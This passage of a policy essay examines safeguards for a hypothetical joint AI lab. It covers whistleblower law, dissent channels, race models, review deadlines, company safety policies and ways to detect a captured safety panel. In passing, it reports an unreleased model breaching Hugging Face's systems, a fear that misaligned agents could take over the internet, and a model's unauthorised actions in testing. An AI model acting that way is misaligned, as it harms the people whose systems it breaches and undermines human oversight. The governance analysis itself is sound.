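The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An engineer outside the safety team may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, though much of what worries AI researchers is dangerous but legal.

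In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, but it too covers only reports about breaches of the law. US federal law has similar gaps. Employees of listed companies have some protection if they report fraud against shareholders. This would help an employee who thought executives were misleading investors about a model, but not one who only thought the model was dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that federal contractors can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, but that this may be hard to prove for a risk nobody has seen before. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Whether US whistleblower law covers the use of an agency's dissent channel is also legally untested.

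### Staff whom national courts can't help

A joint lab founded by treaty would probably escape most of these laws. Governments usually give international organisations immunity from national courts, so that the host country can't control them through lawsuits. This immunity also usually prevents dismissed employees from suing. A lab set up as an ordinary company or non-profit would not have this immunity unless the host government granted it.

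In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the European Space Agency was immune from a suit by two contract workers in Germany, partly because they had another reasonable way to pursue their claim. Organisations therefore offer their staff an internal appeal and then an administrative tribunal. CERN and dozens of others use the International Labour Organization's tribunal in Geneva. Employees must normally exhaust internal appeals before filing there, and must file within 90 days of the final decision. The tribunal can cancel a dismissal or award damages, but it rules on whether the organisation treated its employee lawfully and would not decide whether a model was safe.

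A tribunal can rule against member states, as it did in the case of José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In April 2002, after a campaign by the United States, the organisation's members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. The United States accused him of mismanagement, but he said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. The organisation argued that the tribunal had no power over a decision by its member states. The tribunal disagreed and ruled in July 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful.

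By the time Bustani received damages, someone else had led the organisation for about a year. A government that wanted to remove an AI reviewer for one decision might willingly pay such damages. The lab's charter could prevent this by keeping a dismissed reviewer in her post until an outside judge had held a quick first hearing, perhaps within ten days. If a reviewer were accused of stealing secrets, the lab could instead cut off her access while a substitute voted in her place.

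### Managers, governments and obstructive dissents

Dissent channels work best against managers who filter information. Under the NRC's 2023 rules, when staff sent the commissioners a document that someone had formally disputed, they had to enclose the dissent file. A joint lab could likewise submit its safety case with every unresolved objection attached. If a tester thought her team had wrongly classed 40 unauthorised actions as "known behaviour", the safety panel would read her reasons and management's reply, and would not have to rely on the director's summary.

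The reply to a dissent should come from someone outside the research division, before the panel votes. If the reply is late, the lab could send the dissent straight to the panel and postpone the vote. Without such a rule, a short deadline helps management, which could simply let it pass. In its 2023 directive, the NRC warned against a "schedule-driven process" that ignored how serious or complex an issue was, so a difficult dispute should be able to get more time.

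A surrogate who files an objection and speaks for the dissenter without naming her can reduce the fear of retaliation. The NRC let a manager or the head of the dissent programme do this, but warned that it could not guarantee secrecy. In a small AI team, it may be obvious who wrote a complaint about a test that only two people ran. The surrogate should at least work outside the director's reporting line and, if the complaint concerns a member state's project, should also come from another country.

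None of this helps much when the council of member states makes the final decision. Suppose a tester at the invented lab reports that someone regraded the results for A's model. A and B together hold 60 per cent of the votes on the council that would hear her appeal. She may get a written reply within 15 days and still lose to the government she has accused. Her best protection is that the other members receive her complaint unedited. An outside panel should decide whether the regrading broke the rules, and the council should decide only what risk to accept.

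Governments could also use the channel to delay a rival. If B has six researchers on loan to the lab, each could file a dissent against C's training run. If each dissent pauses the run for 15 working days, filing them one after another would delay it by 90 working days, more than four months. The lab could prevent this by opening a five-day window for objections once the safety case is complete, then reviewing them together in 15 days, for a total delay of 20 days. Later objections would need significant new evidence, a condition the NRC applied to disputes it had already considered.

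Filing a dissent also shouldn't pause the work automatically. The safety panel could decide whether the evidence justified a pause, and the separate emergency procedure would still cover immediate danger. The NRC's rule against considering a dissenter's motives would be useful because the panel would not need to prove that B's government had sent the six researchers, and it would still have to deal with any real fault they had found in C's model.

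## What if every member wants faster approvals because a rival is ahead?

A warning from inside the lab helps only if it reaches someone able and willing to act on it. When member A shields its own project, the other six governments are usually willing, because they share the danger and get little of the benefit. They may no longer be willing if all seven believe a rival outside the lab is about to build a more powerful AI system first.

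Suppose the invented lab plans to finish a new model in December, and its members learn that a foreign company expects to finish a similar one in October. The safety panel's full review takes twelve weeks. Every member now wants to cut it to four, and so does the director, who would want a shorter review even without a rival.

Most safeguards against member states rely on disagreement among the members. If they all want faster approvals, a rule that excludes interested governments from a vote would leave nobody to vote. A panel that is equally lenient with everyone would pass the consistency test from trade law. The members would also have enough votes to dismiss a reviewer, even if dismissal requires a two-thirds majority. Making reviewers answer to the member states normally protects them from the director, but here the members would give them the same instruction as he would.

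The pressure would also be hard to recognise, because nobody has to threaten a reviewer. She may fear the rival as much as her government does, and the director can truthfully tell her that every member state wants her to approve.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why competitors who all fear a disaster might still take too few precautions. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and the larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

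If the winner chose safety level s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But it would have won 1/n of the time without the cut, and in those cases the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

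s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of the model, and having fewer teams reduces it in most, which is one argument for merging national projects into a joint lab.

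Information also makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67 per cent if both teams know each other's. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, because if it were more careful, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it.

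The second team never wins in this version of the model, and its willingness to cut corners only forces the leader to do the same. This should worry members of a lab that everyone knows to be behind, since shortening their review might do little except hurry the rival.

Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple and suggest refinements, such as letting teams have fuzzy information or different levels of enmity. Some of its assumptions may also overstate the rewards of racing. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, but in practice a team that finds a fault early may avoid repeating a long training run. The model also treats each team as a single decision-maker, which is its largest omission for this subject. It therefore explains why a lab's members would want less safety, but leaves out any safety panel that could refuse them. Since nobody has measured μ or e, the percentages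 are not forecasts.

A recent experiment supports part of the argument. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compared participants' own attitudes to risk, the level of risk they faced, and their position in the race as possible causes of unsafe choices. As the title indicates, falling behind drove those choices. An idealised game cannot show how governments would behave, but the result suggests that members would be most tempted to cut a review just after learning that a rival had moved ahead.

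Keeping progress secret has drawbacks, even if it might seem the obvious response to the model's result about information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counts secrecy among the harms of racing because it makes public debate about the risks harder. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can make trust harder to build, even though their own model supports building it.

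### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Launch dates affected NASA's decisions about the shuttle, but two accidents are too few for statistics. Drug approval provides more cases. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Companies and many patients wanted faster approvals, so the pressure came from several sides, as it would in the lab.

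In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA's review deadlines had concentrated approvals in the weeks just before each deadline. They then compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | 95 per cent confidence interval |
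|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the deadline drugs were withdrawn. Companies seldom withdraw drugs, so the confidence intervals are wide and the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

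FDA officials disputed the finding in the same journal, arguing that the data contained errors and that the agency's own analysis did not support the link. Carpenter and his co-authors defended their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which Carpenter wrote with three other researchers in 2012, used richer data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

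The main alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they would reach the deadline more often and also cause more problems later, whatever the reviewers did. The bunching of approvals shows that deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions, but it is weaker evidence that they affected the outcomes. Slow approval also harms patients who would have benefited from a drug, so a few more withdrawals do not prove that the deadlines were a mistake.

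The FDA's fees suggest that a lab's members could try paying for more testers and running the tests in parallel before they cut the review.

### What AI companies say they would do

AI companies already have to plan for a competitor that takes less care. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" these requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon afterwards.

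These are demanding conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and a company can easily misjudge a competitor. Suppose two companies both start with safeguards worth 100 points. Each underestimates the other's safeguards by 10 per cent and keeps its own one point above its estimate. Each will estimate the other's at 90 and lower its own to 91, then estimate about 82 and lower its own to about 83, and so on. At every step, each could sincerely believe that it was the more careful company.

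OpenAI may soon change this rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing framework to classify the company's new model as a critical cybersecurity risk.

Anthropic has gone further in making its promises depend on competitors. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would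 set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The policy's commitments about competitors apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections and delay until it does.

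The invented lab's members face a careless rival that is level with them or ahead, and neither promise covers that situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to. Declining to promise is at least candid, since a company misleads people if its policy still contains an unconditional promise that it privately expects to abandon under pressure.

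Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally approve a report on the risks. If the argument that competitors are imposing the danger anyway plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. A lab could likewise require more people to agree when someone uses the race as a reason for speed.

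Companies can also slow down without waiting for one another. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, while it strengthened its safeguards. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that "voluntary slowdowns" would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Pachocki believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

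### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that a similar group could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

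Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. He does not propose to halt training.

His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access to their work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, though compliance would be hard to verify.

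Anthropic committed to the first step alone, which lets outsiders see how careful the company is being but does not oblige it to slow down while others continue. A sceptic could add that a shared speed limit suits companies that are already ahead. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting regulation. Still, his plan addresses the cause of the members' haste, because they would have much less reason to shorten their twelve-week review if the foreign company accepted one too.

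### Is unanimous haste capture?

The members might be right to hurry. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent if the lab finishes first after a full review, 5 per cent if it finishes first after a short one, and 20 per cent if the rival finishes first. Suppose also that with a full review, the lab has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. The total risk with a full review is then half of 2 plus half of 20, or 11 per cent.

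If q is the lab's chance of being first with a short review, the total risk is 5q + 20(1 − q) per cent, which is below 11 per cent only when q is above 60 per cent. The short review must then raise the lab's chance by more than 10 percentage points to reduce the total risk. If it adds exactly 10 points, the members will have accepted a more dangerous model of their own without reducing the total risk.

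This result depends heavily on the estimates. If the rival's risk is 10 per cent instead of 20, the lab's chance must rise from 50 to above 80 per cent. If the rival responds to the lab's haste by cutting its own precautions, so that its risk rises from 20 to 25 per cent, the lab's chance must exceed 70 per cent. People who want a short review have a reason to overstate both the rival's carelessness and the time they would gain.

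Whether the haste amounts to capture depends on what the members do with the safety panel. Suppose the charter limits the risk from each of the lab's models to 3 per cent. The panel should refuse a model with a 5 per cent risk, even if releasing it would lower the total risk. If the members openly raised the limit, they would be changing policy, perhaps recklessly. It would be capture if they left the limit at 3 per cent and got the panel to report that the model met it.

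People outside the seven countries complicate this answer because they share the danger but have no vote, so the members' agreement cannot count as theirs. But they would also face the 20 per cent risk from the rival, and a short review that raised the lab's chance of winning to 70 per cent would reduce the total risk to 9.5 per cent for them too. If the charter requires the panel to protect everyone, the members' shared wish to win is one of the interests the panel must check, and their unanimity is not evidence that an approval was justified.

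### Slowing down a unanimous council

The lab could make its safety rules harder to loosen than to tighten. A simple majority might be enough to lengthen a review, while shortening one would need all seven members. This would not stop members who all agree to speed up approvals, but governments seldom become equally alarmed at the same time, and a single doubtful member could block the change. The unanimity requirement should cover anything that weakens the review, including a narrower definition of which training runs need approval. Members may hesitate to adopt strict rules that they cannot easily remove, but letting new restrictions expire after a year unless renewed would help.

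Anthropic uses the same procedure to strengthen its safety policy as to weaken it. Its chief executive and the responsible official propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed the July version as current in early December. One revision strengthened oversight by giving the trust power to approve outside reviewers. Another narrowed access to the fully unredacted risk report, which had been guaranteed to all staff with regular clearance and is now guaranteed to at least 200 employees. This flexibility is useful while the science is changing, but it offers little protection against weakening the policy in a panic.

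The company may also publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A lab could instead make any loosening wait 90 days and apply only to training runs that start afterwards. Members then couldn't shorten the review that had made them impatient. The delay would also give them time to check whether the rival was ahead. American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, but the United States later turned out to have had the lead. If the threat is real, though, a 90-day delay could do serious harm.

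During the wait, the members could publish their reasons, including their estimates of the risks and the time they expected to save. Anthropic's policy requires something similar when the company relies on competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead. The company must compare its models and protections with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these reports as a way for the company to signal concern about risk across the industry. Publishing everything could inform the rival and speed up the race, so a lab might give the full evidence to outside reviewers and disclose where it had shortened the public version.

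Requiring outside consent would do more, because it gives a say to someone who does not gain if the lab wins. Industry leaders accept part of this idea. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all want independent testing before release, and that Amodei wants a US agency with the power to block a release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI has since begun, in which four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards. A lab could let scientists from non-member countries decide whether the evidence supported a shorter review. The scientists would need access to secret information about the rival, and the members would have to make sure that none of the scientists worked for the rival.

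Even this protection has a legal limit, because the parties to a treaty can amend or end it if they all agree. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they cannot remove a right they gave to an outside state without that state's consent if they intended the right to be permanent. The lab's founders could therefore give a few non-members a permanent right to approve any loosening of the safety rules. The members might still ignore that right, or leave and move their researchers and chips to a new lab without a safety panel, though the move would probably take longer than the eight weeks they wanted to save.

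## How can captured assent be told from genuine agreement?

When every member state wants a fast approval and the safety panel grants it, the reviewers may have yielded to pressure, or the evidence may have justified approval. The votes would be the same either way, so an outsider needs other evidence, and a standard of proof, to tell which happened.

### What an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) sets out a "gold standard" for diagnosing capture. The accuser must say what the public interest required, specifically enough to be proved wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the interested party. She must also show that the party intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

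A list of approvals cannot establish any of this. Suppose the invented lab's panel has approved 19 of the last 20 requests. Nobody can say whether 19 is too many without knowing how many of the models met the charter's risk threshold. The figure doesn't show a change either, because the panel may have approved just as often when everyone trusted it. It also doesn't show the cause. Carpenter and Moss point out that an industry can benefit from drift, coincidence or mistakes, or from rules that serve the public well. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), a chapter in the same book, adds that the interests of the public and the industry may coincide. In a lab they often would, since management and the public both gain when the panel approves a safe and useful model.

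*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a book review by Wallach, describes two American agencies that looked captured until researchers examined them more closely. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission decided not to open more frequencies to broadcasting. Existing broadcasters were split on the question, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion, but later scholars treated the decision as a favour to them. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, looks worse because some of its officials had taken bribes and lavish gifts. The bribes were a good reason to dismiss people, but they did not prove that oil companies had set the agency's policy, because its emphasis on producing energy had broad public support.

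Wallach finds the standard for proving capture exceptionally hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss concede in a footnote that the proof is incomplete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the case they think comes closest to meeting it. Statistics may not help much. Wallach criticises one contributor for inferring capture from industry's consistent influence over US transport rules, since the data would look the same if companies had won their arguments on the merits.

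A lab that demanded strong proof of capture before doing anything would seldom act, so the evidence it requires should depend on the consequences of acting. A reasonable suspicion could justify a second review, which takes a few weeks, but dismissing a reviewer should require much stronger evidence. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could measure an agency's decisions against the purpose of its statute. A lab could use the numerical limit in its charter as the benchmark.

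Intent would be harder to prove, because management doesn't need to pressure a reviewer who already shares its optimism. *Regulatory Capture* avoids the need to prove intent by treating capture as an attitude of the regulator. On this view, a captured official responds more to who is speaking than to the merits of the argument, and the signs include passivity and a lack of curiosity. Nobody can observe curiosity directly, but an outsider can count the questions a reviewer asked.

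### When everyone agrees

Unanimous evidence can be less convincing than mixed evidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a police line-up. It assumes, based on an earlier experiment, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. The police initially consider guilt and innocence equally likely. If the line-up is known to be fair, each further witness who picks the suspect makes his guilt more likely.

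Suppose that one line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses then pick him 90 per cent of the time whether or not he is guilty. Confidence in his guilt peaks at about 94 per cent after three unanimous witnesses, then falls to 59 per cent after ten. In a fair line-up, ten witnesses who each recognise a guilty man about half the time would all pick him only about once in 700 attempts. When all ten do pick him, bias is therefore the more likely explanation, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt.

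Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges. According to the Talmud, the court acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty. When the model uses modern estimates of how often juries err, the probability of guilt falls as the vote approaches unanimity, which supports the rule. The researchers caution that the exact curves are unlikely to be right because judges who confer do not vote independently.

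In a lab, the hidden common cause might be a director's pressure or a misleading summary that every reviewer relied on. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that all seven reviewers have been captured. Honest reviewers each approve 80 per cent of cases, and captured ones approve 99 per cent. An honest panel would approve unanimously 0.8⁷ of the time, or 21 per cent, and a captured panel 0.99⁷ of the time, or 93 per cent. A unanimous approval is therefore about 4.4 times as likely from a captured panel. It raises the odds of capture from 1:9 to about 4.4:9, or a probability of 33 per cent. A second unanimous approval raises the probability to 69 per cent.

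The result depends heavily on how honest reviewers would behave:

| Honest reviewers | Suspicion at the start | After one unanimous approval | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each approves 80% of cases, independently | 10% | 33% | 69% |
| Each approves 97% of cases, independently | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| All approve together in 80% of cases and refuse together in the rest | 10% | 12% | 15% |

If honest reviewers would approve 97 per cent of cases, it takes 16 unanimous approvals in a row to raise the estimated probability of capture above one half. A lab with four large training runs a year would need four years to produce that many.

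The table's last row no longer assumes that reviewers vote independently, and it assumes that captured reviewers also vote together, approving 99 per cent of the time. It is probably closer to real life than the top row, because reviewers read the same safety case and discuss it, and some models are plainly acceptable or plainly unacceptable. Unanimity is a strong warning only when honest reviewers would have been likely to disagree. To judge how likely disagreement was, the outsider needs to know what the reviewers thought before they met.

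### What to write down

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a lab to complete its record of a decision before anyone acts on it. If staff log a challenge afterwards, the record shows that someone heard the objection, but not that it could have changed the decision. Five kinds of entry would help an outsider look for capture by member states or by lab management.

| Entry | Possible sign of a captured approval | Possible sign of a captured refusal |
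|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer's view, written before discussion | Doubts vanish in the meeting without new evidence or arguments | Reviewers from several countries make one objection in the same words |
| Evidence requested, and requests refused | Reviewers ask for little, or give up when management declines | Each answer leads to another request |
| Time allowed | Reviewers get days for work that they expected to take weeks | Reviewers extend the review without naming an open question |
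| Conditions imposed | Management proposed all of them, or soon obtains exemptions | Reviewers never considered any |
| Decisions changed after challenge | Challenges almost never alter an approval | New evidence almost never alters a refusal |

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Reviewers may ask for little because the safety case is excellent, or keep asking for more because the answers were evasive. Several signs that all favour the same party would be more worrying.

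The written views are the most useful entry. Early on the morning the Challenger launched, the director of the Marshall centre saw Thiokol's fax supporting the launch. Opinions written before the company's private discussion would have shown him that its engineers opposed launching, as its vice-president for engineering had at first. He could then have asked what new data had changed the vice-president's mind, and there was none.

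A reviewer who changes her vote should name the evidence or argument that moved her. Good arguments change minds without new data, so the lab should not treat every such change as suspicious. But "the discussion reassured me" is not enough, because nobody can check it.

The record also has to cover decisions made before the vote. Rosenbacke and colleagues include among these the choice of which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. If management left out the most revealing test, seven honest and independent opinions would all lack the same evidence. Timing matters too, since drug regulators' experience suggests that a review just before a deadline deserves a closer look.

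If a lab published everything, including each reviewer's opinion under their name, the reviewers' governments would know whom to reward. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing a summary and letting the supervisor keep the evidence and the challengers' names, so that a junior employee can object safely. A lab could also give the written views to an outside custodian as soon as the reviewers finish them, so that nobody could revise an opinion to match the result.

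### Planted cases and second opinions

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an approval was correct, because they do not know how dangerous the model was. They can instead test the reviewers with a planted case whose correct answer is known. An examiner might write a safety case for an invented model and hide a serious flaw in it, such as test questions that also appear in the training data. The reviewers would know that some cases are planted, but not which ones.

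An examiner can test a review panel by giving it a case with a planted flaw. Suppose an honest panel would miss the flaw 10 per cent of the time and a captured one 70 per cent. If the examiner initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the panel was captured, its approval of the case raises that to 44 per cent. The panel may also have missed the flaw through incompetence, so the examiner should plant similar flaws in minor projects and in ones that management badly wants. Reviewers who catch the flaw only in the minor projects are more likely to be under pressure than to lack skill.

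The same method can detect captured refusals. The examiner gives four reviewers a sound safety case with member A's name on it and three reviewers the same case with C's name, and each reviewer writes an opinion before the group meets. If reviewers from countries that compete with C object only to the version with C's name, the flaw they describe is probably not why they object. Seven opinions are too few to prove much, but ten trials would produce 70.

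A serious weakness of planted cases is that management has no reason to pressure anyone over a model that does not exist. Even a captured panel might judge such a case fairly, so passing the test is much weaker evidence of independence than failing it is of capture. Fakes are also hard to disguise when everyone in the lab knows about its few large training runs. An examiner could instead alter one test report within a real safety case and correct it before the final vote. This would be more convincing but also more dangerous, so at least two outsiders should hold the unaltered report.

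Scientists from outside the lab could later review the panel's real decisions. They would receive the evidence as it stood on the day of the vote, but not the result or what happened afterwards. Suppose they review 20 decisions and disagree with eight, and in all eight the panel approved a model that they would have refused. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all eight would be approvals only once in 256 times. Still, the outsiders may just have a stricter standard. It would be a stronger sign of capture if the panel were much more lenient than the outsiders on management's favourite projects but only slightly more lenient on others.

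Hiding the outcome also keeps the review fair. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask whether the people responsible had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left critics alone. They compare judging by outcomes to league tables that tempt surgeons to refuse the sickest patients. Reviewers who expected to be blamed for every accident would similarly refuse to approve anything doubtful, which would help a rival government.

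Finding the outsiders may be difficult. Carpenter worries about a shortage of qualified, unbiased auditors, including at universities, which increasingly depend on money from governments and companies. A lab could at least use two teams with different funders and see whether they agree.

### Captured refusals and national loyalty

Three votes can block a run in the invented lab, so a captured refusal need not be unanimous. Suppose that before a vote on C's run, an outsider sees a 10 per cent chance that B, D and E have told their reviewers to stop it. Honest reviewers refuse 20 per cent of cases, and instructed reviewers would refuse this one 90 per cent of the time. If the three reviewers vote independently and all refuse, the probability that they were instructed rises to 91 per cent. If they always vote together, because honest reviewers notice the same flaws and instructed ones have the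 same orders, it rises only to 33 per cent.

The outsider has to name the three suspected reviewers before the vote, because seven honest reviewers voting independently would produce at least three refusals in about 15 per cent of cases, and it is usually easy to think of a motive afterwards for whichever three refused. The tests that trade judges use for disguised obstruction can then help decide whether the stated objection is sincere.

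The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles legal disputes between states, shows how strongly experts may lean towards their own countries. It has 15 permanent judges, each from a different state. A government with no judge of its nationality on the court can appoint an ad hoc judge for its case. The court's statute requires both permanent and ad hoc judges to be impartial.

*Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) examined the court's cases from 1946 to 2004. Judges voted for their home state, or for the state that had appointed them, about 90 per cent of the time. When neither state was involved, they tended to favour states that resembled their own in wealth, culture and political system. The 90 per cent figure alone does not prove bias, because those states might have deserved to win, so the paper used a statistical model to compare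 judges' votes within the same case.

Later studies reached similar results. *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (Ma and Guo, 2017) again found that judges favoured their home or appointing states, this time in the years 2005 to 2016. Judges also favoured states that shared the majority language of their own. *Decision Making on the World Court* (Dyevre, 2025) found that judges divide along much the same lines as their governments do in the UN General Assembly, mainly between pro-Western and anti-Western states. It used only non-unanimous votes, so the result applies to the cases that divided the court.

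Critics can object that states settle their easiest disputes, which leaves the court with cases where the law is unclear and a judge's outlook matters more. Posner and de Figueiredo acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely to explain their results. The coding also loses detail, because it counts a judge who sides with each state on some issues as a vote for only one of them. Defenders of national judges add that even those who vote predictably can make sure the court has understood their state's argument, which makes governments more willing to use the court.

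The main limitation for this subject is that a vote can be biased without being captured. A judge may favour her government because she hopes for reappointment, feels loyal to her country, or sincerely holds the views for which it chose her. The votes would look the same, but only the hope of reappointment gives the government leverage over her while she serves. Job security may still affect how judges vote. Ma and Guo cite an older study of the ICJ and its predecessor, covering 1922 to 1967, in which about 91 per cent of ad hoc judges supported their government's position, compared with about 70 per cent of permanent judges. The two groups sat in different cases, so the gap only hints at an effect of job security.

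A lab could borrow the method of comparing colleagues on the same case. Suppose that the reviewer from member state A approves 95 per cent of A's projects while her colleagues approve 75 per cent of them, and that they all approve other members' projects at the same rate. The 20-point gap is better evidence of national bias than her overall approval rate. But Posner and de Figueiredo had almost six decades of judgments, and the lab would have to decide what to do about her much sooner. It could let her explain A's projects to the panel but give her vote on them to a substitute, which would not require proof that anyone had captured her.

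### Staged dissent and tidy records

Anyone who controls a panel and knows that unanimity looks suspicious can arrange a dissent. In the example with 80 per cent approval, a vote of six to one is much more likely from an honest panel than from a captured one, so seeing it would lower the outsider's suspicion of capture from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. Approval takes only five votes, so a director who controls all seven reviewers can have one or two vote no and still get the model approved. If a lab copied the Sanhedrin's rule and rejected unanimous approvals, such a director would almost have to arrange a dissent.

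A lab's official objector could find flaws that others had missed, but her dissent would not be evidence of the panel's independence, because objecting would be her job. The Catholic Church had such an objector for four centuries, a "devil's advocate" paid to argue against every candidate for sainthood. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that after Pope John Paul II stripped the office of its power in 1983, he canonised more people than his predecessors of the previous five centuries together. This might show that the objector had been effective, but the same pope changed the rule and chose the saints, so the increase may instead reflect his own wish to canonise more people.

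Staged dissent should usually do little to obstruct the party that arranged it. An outsider could check whether a dissenter ever votes no when her vote would decide the result, and whether her objections ever lead to a delay, another test or a condition that management dislikes. A reviewer who objects only when enough colleagues have already agreed to settle the result may be sincere and unlucky, but if this goes on for years, it deserves an explanation.

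Reviewers can fake independence by agreeing on an answer in private and then writing separate statements. Different wording is weak evidence of independence, because a language model can quickly rephrase one opinion several ways. Shared mistakes are more revealing. If four reviewers repeat a wrong figure that appears only in management's summary, they probably did not look at the test results. Computer logs kept by someone outside the lab can show which files each reviewer opened and for how long, but not whether the reviewer read them.

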